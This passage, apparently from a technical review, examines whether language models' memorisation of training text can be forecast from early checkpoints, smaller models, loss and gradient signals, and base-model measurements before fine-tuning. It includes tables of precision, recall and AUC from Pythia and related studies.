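| 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 | 0.78 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 | 0.88 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.97 |

By the first checkpoint, the model had trained on every sequence in this test but had memorised only 54% as many as the finished model would. That share then rose by 7 to 10 percentage points between checkpoints, except over the last seventh of the run, when it rose by only 3. Later copies of the same passages in the training data probably explain part of the rise.

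The cost formula, 6 × weights × tokens, makes it possible to compare a checkpoint with a smaller model at the same price. A full run of the 6.9-billion-weight model processes about 299 billion tokens and costs

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (2.99 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.24 × 10²² operations.

A run of the 12-billion-weight model stopped at 85 million sequences has processed about 174 billion tokens and costs

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (1.74 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.25 × 10²² operations.

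At almost the same training cost, the smaller model found 79.5% of the memorised sequences and the checkpoint found 71.1%. The gap is almost the same for the deduplicated models, at 80.7% and 72.4%. However, the smaller model's recall is for the whole training set, while the checkpoint's is for only the first 23 million sequences, about a sixth of it. A checkpoint at 85 million sequences has not yet trained on the remaining 61 million, so it is of little use for predicting which of those the finished model will memorise.

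The same pattern holds for trials that use less compute. Training the 1.4-billion-weight model takes 12% of the compute of the full run and gives a recall of 0.554, while training the large model to its first checkpoint takes 16% and gives a recall of 0.500.

If the forecast is acceptable and the developer continues training, a checkpoint requires no extra compute except for testing, because it is part of the full run. The 6.9-billion-weight trial model adds 57.5% to the compute, although the developer also gets a usable smaller model. A developer who expects to abandon few runs might therefore choose the checkpoint despite its lower recall.

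Biderman and colleagues also plotted recall against training compute for partly trained models of every size. Below about 1% of the full run's compute, larger models gave better forecasts than smaller ones trained with the same compute. Between about 1% and 10%, size made no difference. Above 10%, the best choice was the smallest model that could use all the available compute without training on more tokens than the full run. With 23% of the full run's compute, that would mean training the 2.8-billion-weight model to the end instead of stopping a larger one part-way.

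They also advise putting the sensitive sequences at the front of the training data so that a trial run reaches them early. This advice relies on the Pythia finding that position in the training order makes no difference to memorisation, but later work has undermined that finding. The Hubble models forgot passages that appeared only early in training, and two studies described below found that models memorise recently seen data more.

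Moving sensitive text to the start of training may still be sensible, since it probably lowers the risk of memorisation. But the developer then has to leave it there, because a forecast for a passage seen early is a poor guide to whether the model would memorise the same passage if it came near the end.

### The correction

The first version of the paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion about checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues originally reported that the 12-billion-weight model's first checkpoint had a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.918, but the final version gives a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 0.500. The two values are also swapped for every other checkpoint in the table.

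The correction matters because the method is meant to catch leaks. On the original figures, a developer who stopped the run after 16% of training would find more than nine in ten of the sequences that the finished model would memorise, with some false alarms. On the corrected figures, the developer would find half. The first version of the paper also advised engineers to train the largest model their budget allowed for a small number of steps. The final version instead recommends the smallest suitable model, and describes checkpoints as similarly ineffective once cost is taken into account. It includes a note attributing the mistake to an error in the analysis code.

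The original conclusion, that checkpoints are better predictors than smaller models, is still in circulation. EleutherAI, which built Pythia, still shows the first version's abstract on its web page for the paper by Biderman and colleagues. Biderman and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2026 position paper, although elsewhere in that paper they call the method insufficient and the question open. The claim is true only if compute is ignored. The checkpoint at 126 million sequences has a higher recall than the 6.9-billion-weight model, 0.916 against 0.795, but by then 86% of the full run is complete.

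### Is memorisation "emergent"?

Biderman and colleagues describe memorisation as both emergent and predictable in their paper's title. In research on language models, "emergent" usually describes an ability that small models lack and that appears suddenly once models pass a certain size (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Biderman and colleagues use the word more loosely, for cases where nobody could have predicted from the behaviour of smaller models that a large model would memorise certain data. They concede that the analogy with emergent abilities is incomplete, and also use the term "semi-emergent".

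The number of memorised sequences rises without a sudden jump as the models grow, from 0.21 of the largest model's total to 0.30, 0.43, 0.55, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.90. It is hard to predict which sequences make up each increase. By the paper's definition, whether those sequences count as emergent depends on how good the forecast is, and this forecast uses only one yes-or-no result per sequence from the smaller model.

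A test that demands an exact match can also make gradual learning look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues made this objection to emergent abilities in general in 2023. The survey summarises their argument: exact-match scores show sharp jumps, while the probabilities underneath change smoothly. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each of 32 tokens right, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect continuation is then

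p³²

which is 3% when p is 0.90, 19% when it is 0.95 and 72% when it is 0.99. A modest improvement per token turns a rare event into a likely one.

Real passages do not behave quite like this, as the spike of perfect scores in the largest Pythia models shows. But the same thing can happen within a single passage. Suppose a smaller and a larger model both give a probability near 1 to every correct token except one, a surname. The smaller model gives the correct surname a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50, so greedy decoding picks the wrong one and the passage fails the test. If the larger model gives the correct surname 0.50 and the wrong one 0.45, the passage passes, although the probability of the correct surname has risen by only 0.05.

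One way to follow such changes is to record the highest loss on any token in the passage, with each token scored after the correct preceding text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes this measure as a continuous counterpart to exact match. A token with a probability above one half must be the model's first choice, and a probability of one half corresponds to a loss of 0.69. If the highest loss is below 0.69, the model will therefore reproduce the passage exactly under greedy decoding. A passage whose highest loss is slightly above 0.69 in a small model would be an obvious candidate for memorisation in a larger one.

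Biderman and colleagues flagged only sequences that the smaller model reproduced perfectly, so their recall figures apply only to that rule. A rule that also flagged sequences the smaller model almost reproduced would catch more of those that only the larger model memorises, but with lower precision. Their experiments don't show how many more it would catch.

There is also direct evidence that the exact-match label is fragile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, repeated the 32-token test on sequences sampled from Biderman and colleagues' published lists of memorised text for each Pythia model. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences failed. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and Eichin and colleagues suspect the cause was small numerical differences between computers and software. They tested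 only 64 memorised sequences per model and excluded code and repetitive text.

If that rate held generally, two tests of the finished 12-billion-weight model on different equipment would not agree perfectly. Some of the disagreement between the 6.9-billion-weight and 12-billion-weight models could therefore come from the measurement. The effect probably isn't uniform, though. The smallest model's flags were correct 95.6% of the time, presumably because it memorises mostly text that the large model reproduces by a wide margin.

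The choice of scoring method does not explain everything that researchers have called emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports three text-generation tasks on which the jump remained under scores that gave partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on multiple-choice exams still began to improve at a particular level of pretraining loss when measured by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, models trained on addition with different random seeds still fell into separate clusters when scored by their worst token.

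All three results concern skills such as arithmetic and answering exam questions. They show that a continuous score can reveal a real jump as well as remove a false one, so finding out whether memorisation jumps requires measuring it directly with graded scores.

### Other models and graded scores

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, sorted training sequences into five bands by memorisation score, from very low to very high, and tracked them across the 410-million-weight, 2.8-billion-weight and largest Pythia models. Most sequences stayed in the same band, and over 90% of highly memorised sequences remained highly memorised. Sequences moved less between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones.

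The small models have poor recall despite this stability because so few sequences are memorised. According to Biderman and colleagues' figures, the largest model memorises only about 0.6% of the sequences that the 2.8-billion-weight model fails to reproduce. Those sequences still make up a third of everything the largest model memorises, and a forecast based on the smaller model misses them.

Chen and colleagues also found that the number of perfectly memorised sequences grew faster with model size than the number of partly memorised ones. This is a reason to doubt that including near-misses would make the forecast reliable. If many sequences go from a low score to a perfect one between two model sizes, the smaller model's scores would do little to predict which sequences the larger model will memorise. The loss on each token, measured after the correct preceding text, might still help, because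 an early error does not affect the loss on later tokens.

The 2026 position paper cites one replication of the forecasting work, *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023). They trained Amber, a model with 7 billion weights, on data divided into 360 chunks, and released a checkpoint for each. They took 1,000 sequences from every chunk and applied the same 32-token test. Amber reproduced more than 1% of the sequences, and its scores spiked at 1, as Pythia's did. The results at different checkpoints were strongly correlated, for both the graded score and the yes-or-no test.

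This confirms several of the patterns in Pythia but does not replicate the forecast itself. Liu and colleagues had no smaller models to compare with Amber, and they did not report precision or recall. A strong correlation can also hide poor recall. When memorisation is rare, the correlation between two yes-or-no results is roughly

√(precision × recall)

The forecast from the first Pythia checkpoint misses half of the memorised sequences, yet its correlation is √(0.918 × 0.500), or about 0.68, which many people would call strong.

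Liu and colleagues found that Amber's checkpoints memorised the most recent chunk of training data much more than earlier chunks. The memorisation score on each chunk dipped once the model moved on to other data, then rose again with further training.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured the effect of data order more carefully and used a graded score throughout. Their score was the log-likelihood of a sequence, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. A model's log-likelihood on any text tends to improve as training goes on, whether or not it trained on that text. To separate the two effects, they compared the improvement on sequences from one part of training with the improvement over the same period on sequences held out of training:

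memorisation = (improvement on trained text) − (improvement on held-out text)

Lesci and colleagues measured memorisation using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in the first pass over the deduplicated Pile. Averaged over groups of sequences, memorisation in the 12-billion-weight model was predictable from models as small as 410 million weights. The two smallest models predicted it less well. The 70-million-weight model showed no lasting memorisation by this measure, and Lesci and colleagues cite earlier evidence that both models were unstable in training.

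The final model also retained most from the last batches it had trained on. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this is because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Large steps early in the run would overwrite what the model had just learned, while the small steps at the end would leave it in place. The researchers note that their result conflicts with the earlier finding on Pythia, and think differences in the measure and the statistical method may explain this.

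Their forecast works much better than the one Biderman and colleagues tested, but it only predicts averages. They show that a model with 3% as many weights can predict how strongly the largest model will memorise an average sequence from a given stage of training. Averaging removes the differences between individual sequences, and an engineer with a list of sensitive records needs to know those differences.

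Chen and colleagues followed individual sequences and found a few that a smaller model had memorised well but a larger one had not. They suggest that models memorise some sequences at random, not because of any property of the text. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the two models differ in size as well as in their random starting weights.

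## How early in training do memorised examples stand apart?

Before a Pythia model has completed 1% of its training, the passages it will have memorised by the end already have a lower average loss than other passages. Telling individual passages apart takes longer. After 7% of training, a classifier that combined the loss with measurements of the model's gradients was right about 90% of the time on a small, balanced sample. On a real dataset, where memorised passages are rare, most of the passages it flagged would be false positives.

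These results come from Eichin and colleagues, who studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on deduplicated data. They investigated what raises or lowers the loss on a passage. The forecasts from unfinished runs described above were based only on whether a checkpoint reproduced a passage exactly, and after 16% of training they missed half of what the 12-billion-weight model went on to memorise.

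For each model they sampled 128 passages of 64 tokens, half of which the finished model had memorised. Following the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, 32 of the memorised passages were "recited", with more than five copies in the training data, and 32 were "recollected", with five or fewer. The other 64 passages were controls that the finished model did not reproduce, split by number of copies in the same way.

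### Splitting a change in loss into its causes

Each training step raises or lowers the loss on any given passage x. Eichin and colleagues split that change exactly into parts:

loss on x after the step − loss on x before = (contributions of the sequences in the batch) + (contribution of momentum) + (contribution of weight decay)

If x is in the batch, one of the contributions in the first bracket is its own, and the rest come from other data. Momentum is the part of each step that carries over from earlier steps. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero to keep the weights from growing too large.

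Each contribution is a product of three numbers:

contribution = − sensitivity × update size × alignment

Sensitivity measures how strongly the loss on x responds when the weights move. Update size is how far this particular cause moves them. Alignment compares the direction of the movement with the direction that would lower the loss on x fastest, on a scale from −1 to 1. An alignment of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means the movement has no effect on the loss on x, and a negative value means the movement makes the model worse at predicting x.

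Suppose, using invented numbers, that a passage has a sensitivity of 2 and that its own occurrence in the batch moves the weights by 0.01 with an alignment of 0.35. This lowers its loss by 2 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.007. If the rest of the batch moves the weights by 0.1 with an alignment of −0.05, it raises the loss by 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01. The passage's loss therefore rises by 0.003, so the model predicts it slightly worse after training on it.

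Pythia's public checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues could not replay the actual training steps. Instead, at each checkpoint they simulated one step on 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, plus the passages they were studying. They left out momentum and estimated how the optimiser would have scaled each weight's update. Their measurements therefore describe the effect a passage would have had at that point in training, which may differ from the effect of its actual occurrences.

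### Separation in the first 1,000 steps

In the 1-billion-weight model, average loss on recited passages had separated from that on the controls by step 256 of 143,000, and loss on recollected passages had separated by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the share for the controls. Exact reproduction came later, because a passage fails the 32-token test if even one token is wrong.

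The model cannot have learned most of the rare passages by step 1,000, because it had trained on only 1% of the data by then. One pass over the deduplicated Pile takes about 99,000 steps. A recollected passage has at most five copies, so if they fall at random in the data, the chance that the model had trained on at least one of them is about 5% or less. By step 10,000, the chance is still only about 10% for a passage with a single copy.

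The early gap for rare passages must therefore come largely from the text itself. Passages that the model will later memorise are easier to predict from the start, perhaps because they resemble other text in the data, as Huang and colleagues found for most of Pythia's rare memorised sequences. A forecast can use this signal whatever its cause, but a developer might get some of the same information without training a model, by looking for near-copies and templates in the data.

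To see whether the signals could identify individual passages, Eichin and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to measurements from one checkpoint at a time. The inputs were the passage's loss, its sensitivity, the size of its own update, and its alignment with its own update, with other data and with weight decay. They repeatedly fitted the classifier on five-sixths of the passages and tested it on the rest.

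| Model, at step 10,000 | Loss alone | Loss plus five measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 84.4% (108 of 128) | 90.6% (116 of 128) |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 77.3% (99 of 128) | 88.3% (113 of 128) |

For the 1-billion-weight model, every version of the classifier scored only 67% to 69% up to step 256, compared with 50% for guessing, so the visible gap between the averages at that point did little to help sort individual passages. The classifier using the five measurements without the loss reached 75.0% at step 10,000. The combined classifier peaked at 96.1% by step 40,000, more than a quarter of the way through the run.

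Loss separates memorised passages from control passages less clearly in larger models because those models also predict the controls well. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, loss alone did not match the combined classifier until the final checkpoint. Eichin and colleagues did not test larger models, but if the trend continues, a developer who watches only the loss of a much larger model would get less warning, and the other measurements would matter more.

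The experiment used only 128 passages, so an accuracy of 90.6% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The extra measurements raised the number of passages classified correctly by 8 in one model and 14 in the other.

### Why common text needs repeating and some rare text does not

The groups differed most clearly in how well each passage aligned with its own update. For most of training in the 1-billion-weight model, this alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. One more occurrence of a recited passage therefore moves the weights towards reproducing it about twice as directly as one more occurrence of a control passage does.

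The rest of training also interferes most with recited passages. From about step 256, updates from other data were negatively aligned with these passages, and increasingly so until the end of the run. Weight decay worked against them too. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training keeps overwriting these passages, so the model needs further copies to restore them. For recollected passages, the alignment with other data stayed near zero. The model stores them in a way that later training mostly leaves intact, so a few copies can be enough.

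Freedom from interference explains how a rare passage survives, but it does not predict which rare passages the model will memorise, because the controls also had an alignment near zero. The recollected group also contains only passages that survived, since a rare passage that other data had overwritten would have failed the final test and counted as a control.

Eichin and colleagues also set to zero the weights that had contributed most to lowering the loss on memorised passages. When they chose these weights using measurements from only the first 2,000 steps, zeroing about 0.02% of the weights in the finished 1-billion-weight model stopped it from reproducing almost all of the memorised passages. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling one attention head (a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens) in the first layer had nearly the same effect, though it also raised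 the loss on the controls by about 0.25. Some of the mechanisms that memorisation depends on therefore seem to form very early. But many passages share such a mechanism, so finding it does not show which of them the model will memorise.

Larger models memorise faster and forget less. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it most likely given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes over a 103-million-token dataset to memorise 90% of its tokens. When models forgot, the share of tokens still memorised fell to a floor, which was higher in larger models.

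Eichin and colleagues agree that larger models forget less, which they attribute to other data and weight decay interfering less with memorised passages. But their results contradict the finding that larger models memorise faster. Part of the disagreement may come from how memorisation was measured. Tirumala and colleagues counted every correctly predicted token, including those a model could have predicted without training on the passage, and larger models predict more of these.

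Tirumala and colleagues also found that models learn nouns, proper nouns and numerals sooner than verbs and adjectives. They suggest that names and numbers help to identify a passage. To test this, they put a document number at the start of each training example. The model memorised faster, although part of the gain came from enlarging its vocabulary to hold the numbers. Names and numbers are also what privacy reviewers most want to protect, so a passage's average loss may not show how early the model learns its most sensitive words.

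### What 90% accuracy means when memorisation is rare

Half of the passages in the classifier's test were memorised. In a training set, the share is usually a few per cent at most and often far lower. Precision depends on that share, the base rate:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Eichin and colleagues report overall accuracy, so the table assumes that the classifier for the 1-billion-weight model has the same error rate on memorised and non-memorised passages. Under that assumption, the classifier flags 90.6% of the memorised passages and 9.4% of the others. The table applies these rates to a million passages.

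| Share of passages memorised | Memorised passages flagged | Other passages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 453,000 | 47,000 | 90.6% |
| 1% | 9,060 | 93,060 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 906 | 93,906 | 1.0% |

At a base rate of 1%, about one in eleven flagged passages is memorised, and at 0.1%, about one in a hundred. Flagged passages are still nine or ten times as likely to be memorised as a random passage, so a reviewer could use the classifier to choose which documents to read first. With the loss alone, about 5% of flagged passages would be memorised at the 1% base rate. For half of the flags to be correct at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.4% to about 0.9%.

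A stricter threshold would raise precision but miss more memorised passages, and Eichin and colleagues do not report the classifier's results at other thresholds. Because their groups were balanced, the classifier could not use the number of copies, which is a strong predictor in real data. However, they excluded code and repetitive text, so the figures may not apply to large parts of a training set. All the controls came from the end of the training data, whereas the memorised passages could come from elsewhere in it.

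The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. To measure sensitivity, Eichin and colleagues averaged the gradient over 100 points between the old and new weights for each passage, which amounts to processing 6,400 tokens for a passage of 64. The training run processed about 3,000 tokens for each full sequence in the dataset, so scoring the start of every sequence at one checkpoint would need roughly twice as much computation as training the model. Eichin and colleagues call this infeasible and present the classifier as a proof of concept. They suggest looking for substitutes that need less computation among the gradients that training computes anyway.

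Loss takes much less computation to measure. Measuring it on the first 64 tokens of every sequence would add less than 1% to the computation of the full run, on top of the 7% needed to reach step 10,000. For now, loss is the only one of these early signals that a developer could realistically measure on a whole training set.

### Memories that disappear and return

Early forecasts are harder because models often stop reproducing a memorised passage and then start again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, a 2025 paper, tracked which email addresses could be extracted from models as training went on. It describes a continuous cycle of forgetting and memorising, in which addresses that a model had stopped producing reappeared at later checkpoints. Many addresses were not extractable straight after the model had trained on them. Which addresses leak therefore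 depends partly on which checkpoint the developer releases.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied this with text that seemed to appear only once. They chose passages that software could not compress by more than a fifth, and discarded any that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text. They then prompted the model with 32 tokens from a passage and compared the next 64 it generated with the original. The score was the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to make the two match, so an extra token adds only one to the score.

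Researchers tracked the 1-billion-weight Pythia model from step 10,000 to step 43,000, and the 7-billion-weight Amber model over a similar stretch. The memorisation scores of individual passages rose and fell between checkpoints, but the average stayed roughly constant, and passages became memorised about as often as they were forgotten. The vast majority were not memorised at any point.

Duan and colleagues then picked passages that the Pythia model reproduced badly at step 10,000 but almost perfectly at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They added a little random noise to every weight of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the best continuation for each passage. The noise recovered these passages, but not passages that the model never memorised or had not yet trained on. Generating 200 continuations at random from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the first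 group. They call the passages in that group latent memories, and argue that later training acts on them much like random noise.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can encode a passage it does not currently produce, but weaker evidence that one exposure was enough. The two examples Duan and colleagues print are an automatic message from a software help channel and a website's disclaimer about product claims. Text of this kind usually exists in many slightly different versions, which a search for exact runs of 30 tokens can miss. The models may have learned the passages from those versions.

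Exact reproduction at a single checkpoint is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Latent memories had a much lower loss than passages the model had not memorised, even while the model could not reproduce them, so measuring loss would flag many that a verbatim test misses. However, *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of fine-tuning and privacy, cautions that a failure to recover information directly shows neither that the model has deleted it nor that it still holds it intact.

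### Does it matter when a passage appears?

Biderman and colleagues, who developed the Pythia models, concluded that training order had little effect on memorisation. They had expected passages near the end of training to be at greater risk, because later data might overwrite earlier data. They counted the memorised sequences in each group of 512 training sequences, and the counts fit a Poisson distribution extremely well. This is the pattern that appears when events occur independently at a constant rate.

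Their test would have missed a gentle trend. At the 12-billion-weight model's overall rate, a group of 512 sequences contains about eight memorised ones, and that number varies widely by chance. If the rate had climbed steadily from 10% below average at the start of training to 10% above it at the end, the variance of the counts would have been only about 3% larger than with a constant rate, which is hard to see in a plot of their distribution.

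Two later studies used graded measurements and did find a trend. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, by Lesci and colleagues, found that the model retained the last batches best, but it also measured the effect of each batch right after the model had trained on it. This immediate effect was strongest early in training, roughly when the learning rate was highest. Each batch's effect then faded as training continued and levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the first pass, the effect of many early batches was no longer detectable.

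Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, reached the same conclusion while looking for a way to prove that one model derives from another. They took up to a million 64-token sequences from the training data of several Pythia and OLMo models, and correlated the probability each model assigned to a sequence with the sequence's position in the training order. Sequences seen later in training were slightly more probable. This correlation was almost absent in a Pythia model trained on the data in a different order, so the effect comes from the order, not the text.

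The correlation between training order and memorisation was highly statistically significant but tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, order accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how the sequences rank, so knowing when a passage appeared barely helps predict whether the model will memorise it. The effect shows up only across many thousands of sequences. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) now treat the original null result as superseded in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*.

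Timing matters more when a developer deliberately arranges the data, as in the Hubble experiments, which placed every copy of a passage in the first or last quarter of training. It also matters when strings are repeated many times in a row. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), researchers trained a 1-billion-weight Pythia model on one random string after another, with 50 passes over each. The model took 29 passes to learn the first string with 99% accuracy, but only 8 to learn a new one after it had memorised 15 others. It also forgot later strings more slowly than earlier ones. Practice made the model better at memorising, which no property of the new string would have predicted.

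In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues report evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. They suggest an interaction between the model's unused capacity, its existing ability with language, and the other text competing for space at that stage. Nobody has yet combined these effects into one forecast.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found evidence that the public 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labelled as deduplicated had in fact trained on the original Pile. The odds against their test result arising by chance were about 10⁶⁰ to one. Studies that relied on the label, as Eichin and colleagues did for one of their six models, may have miscounted the copies of training examples that model saw.

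### Early prediction during fine-tuning

Early signals may be easier to use in fine-tuning, because the dataset is small enough to score every example and the developer can feasibly stop and start again. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, propose a method for identifying memorised examples before the final model exists. They report that it works from early in training and needs little computation, and they support it with theoretical results. They also say it adapts easily to other classifiers, including image models trained from scratch.

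A classifier outputs labels, not text, so memorisation in this setting cannot mean word-for-word reproduction. The method's success therefore does not show that the same signals would identify passages that a fine-tuned chatbot will repeat. The method also requires a developer to begin training, whereas Borkar and colleagues try to forecast memorisation from the base model before fine-tuning starts.

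## Can memorisation be forecast before fine-tuning begins?

A developer can forecast much of what a model will memorise in fine-tuning by measuring how the base model responds to each example. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier on such measurements. When they ranked a million extracts from web pages by predicted risk, the top 1% contained about 95% of the sequences that the model later memorised. For a million extracts from chatbot conversations, the top 1% contained only 7% of the memorised sequences.

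Dentan and colleagues make their predictions later, once fine-tuning has lowered the median loss by 95%.

### Six measurements and one labelled run

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way on a million sequences from one source, then tested which sequences it had memorised. Using the results as labels, they trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict memorisation from six measurements made before fine-tuning. To score new data, a developer makes the same measurements and applies the classifier, without fine-tuning a model on that data.

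The sources were web pages (FineWeb), company emails (Enron), books (PG-19), code (The Stack), mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath) and conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat). The main base models were versions of Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. In most experiments, Borkar and colleagues removed near-duplicate sequences from the classifier's data so that it could not succeed just by spotting them.

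| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Zlib entropy | Compress the text with the program zlib and count the bytes |
| Perplexity | Raise e to the power of the average loss per token |
| Loss variance | Calculate how much the loss varies from token to token |
| Gradient norm | Calculate the length of the gradient, which shows how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights |
| Absolute one-step drop | Take one training step on this sequence alone and subtract the new loss from the old |
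| Relative one-step drop | Divide the absolute drop by the starting loss |

Only zlib entropy can be measured without a model. The last two measurements simulate a tiny amount of fine-tuning. For each sequence, Borkar and colleagues took one training step with a learning rate of 0.00002, recorded the new loss and restored the original weights. On average, memorised sequences compressed better, had lower perplexity and a more even loss, and had a larger relative drop in loss after the step.

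One of the memorised sequences from The Stack is documentation describing an "HTML font family - the typeface that will be applied by the web browser". It repeats words such as "font" and "web browser", which zlib can store compactly. Pythia's average loss on the 50-token continuation was 1.271, a perplexity of about 3.6, which is roughly equivalent to choosing between three or four equally likely tokens each time.

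After one step on this passage, its loss fell by 0.1016, or 8%. The average drop in The Stack was about 2.1% for memorised sequences and 0.5% for the rest. The published example doesn't include the gradient norm, but a standard approximation for small steps gives an estimate:

drop in loss ≈ learning rate × (gradient norm)²

0.1016 ≈ 0.00002 × (gradient norm)², so the gradient norm is about 71

The approximation also suggests that the gradient norm and the absolute drop carry much the same information.

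Loss variance can distinguish examples that have the same average loss. Four tokens with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.8 have an average loss of 1.275, as do four tokens with losses of 1.275 each, but the variance is 4.1 in the first case and zero in the second. In the first case, the model already predicts three of the tokens almost perfectly, but the one very hard token is enough to prevent an exact copy.

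### How well the measurements separate memorised text

Borkar and colleagues first tested the classifier by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on four-fifths of the labelled examples and testing it on the rest. The table gives the AUC for each source.

| Source | Memorised by Pythia | Pythia, zlib entropy only | Pythia, perplexity and loss variance | Pythia, all six | Qwen, all six | Llama, all six |
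|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| PG-19 | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| The Stack | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.938 |
| WildChat | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.875 |
| Enron | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.892 | 0.850 |

Compressibility alone was a weak predictor, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.78 across the three models. Most of the predictive power came from the measurements that use the base model. The three gradient-based ones alone reached an AUC of 0.996 on FineWeb.

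Compressibility played a much larger role in an earlier study. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) predicted what a small "student" model would memorise while learning to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Compressibility was the most important input to their main classifier. A simpler version using only compressibility and the teacher's perplexity reached an AUC of 0.9998.

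The two results may differ because the later study discarded sequences that the base model could already reproduce, which probably included much of the most repetitive text. Also, the teacher had already trained on the same data, so its perplexity was a much more direct clue than that of a base model before fine-tuning.

The near-perfect score also looks less impressive at a realistic base rate. The distillation test had three non-memorised examples for every memorised one, whereas the student memorised only 706 of a million sequences. At the same error rates, the simpler classifier would catch all 706 but flag about 2,700 sequences in total, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

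Pythia's high score on Enron probably overstates how well the method would work on a private email archive. Pythia trained on the Pile, which includes Enron emails, so its loss on them reflects earlier training on the same collection. Qwen and Llama had lower AUCs, at 0.892 and 0.850. They may have trained on the emails too, since their developers have not published their training data.

### What a reviewer finds in the top 1%

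In practice, a developer has a whole dataset to review, including duplicates, and most of it will not be memorised. Borkar and colleagues therefore scored a second, separate million sequences from each source and compared the resulting ranking with the sequences that a new fine-tuning run memorised. They left out Enron because the first run had used the whole archive.

The table shows what a reviewer would find among the 10,000 sequences ranked riskiest for Pythia. The number memorised is calculated from the published precision and recall. The best possible recall is what a perfect ranking would achieve if the reviewer checked the same number of sequences.

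| Source | Memorised, out of a million | Recall in top 1% | Best possible recall | Recall using perplexity alone | Precision in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | about 92 | 94.6% | 100% | 89.1% | 0.9% |
| PG-19 | about 620 | 97.9% | 100% | 96.4% | 6.1% |
| OpenWebMath | about 1,460 | 73.5% | 100% | 39.1% | 10.7% |
| The Stack | about 14,000 | 32.8% | 71% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| WildChat | about 39,000 | 7.2% | 26% | 7.3% | 28.2% |

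Much of the gap between FineWeb and WildChat comes from the size of the review budget. A review of 10,000 sequences could include all 92 of FineWeb's memorised sequences but at most about a quarter of WildChat's 39,000. The reviewer would still find about 2,800 memorised sequences in WildChat, compared with 87 in FineWeb.

The ranking itself was also worse on WildChat, where it found 7.2% out of a possible 26%. This is probably partly because the classifier was trained on deduplicated data without copy counts, while the test data included duplicates. In a separate cross-validation that kept duplicates, compressibility and copy counts together reached an AUC of 0.960 on WildChat, compared with 0.791 for perplexity and loss variance. A developer with a large set of chat logs should therefore count copies first. Borkar and colleagues do not report how much copy counts would improve recall in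 the top 1%.

For web pages and books, perplexity alone predicted memorisation nearly as well as the full classifier, and perplexity needs no labelled run. The extra measurements helped most on OpenWebMath, where they almost doubled recall.

The measurements also took Borkar and colleagues about 1,100 GPU hours across the whole study, compared with about 370 to fine-tune the models and test what they had memorised. Most of the 1,100 hours went on models with 7 billion weights or more. A developer who can do a trial run might do better to fine-tune the model, test it directly and start again without the memorised text. The forecast saves computation mainly if the developer uses only perplexity, which needs a single pass through the base model with no gradients.

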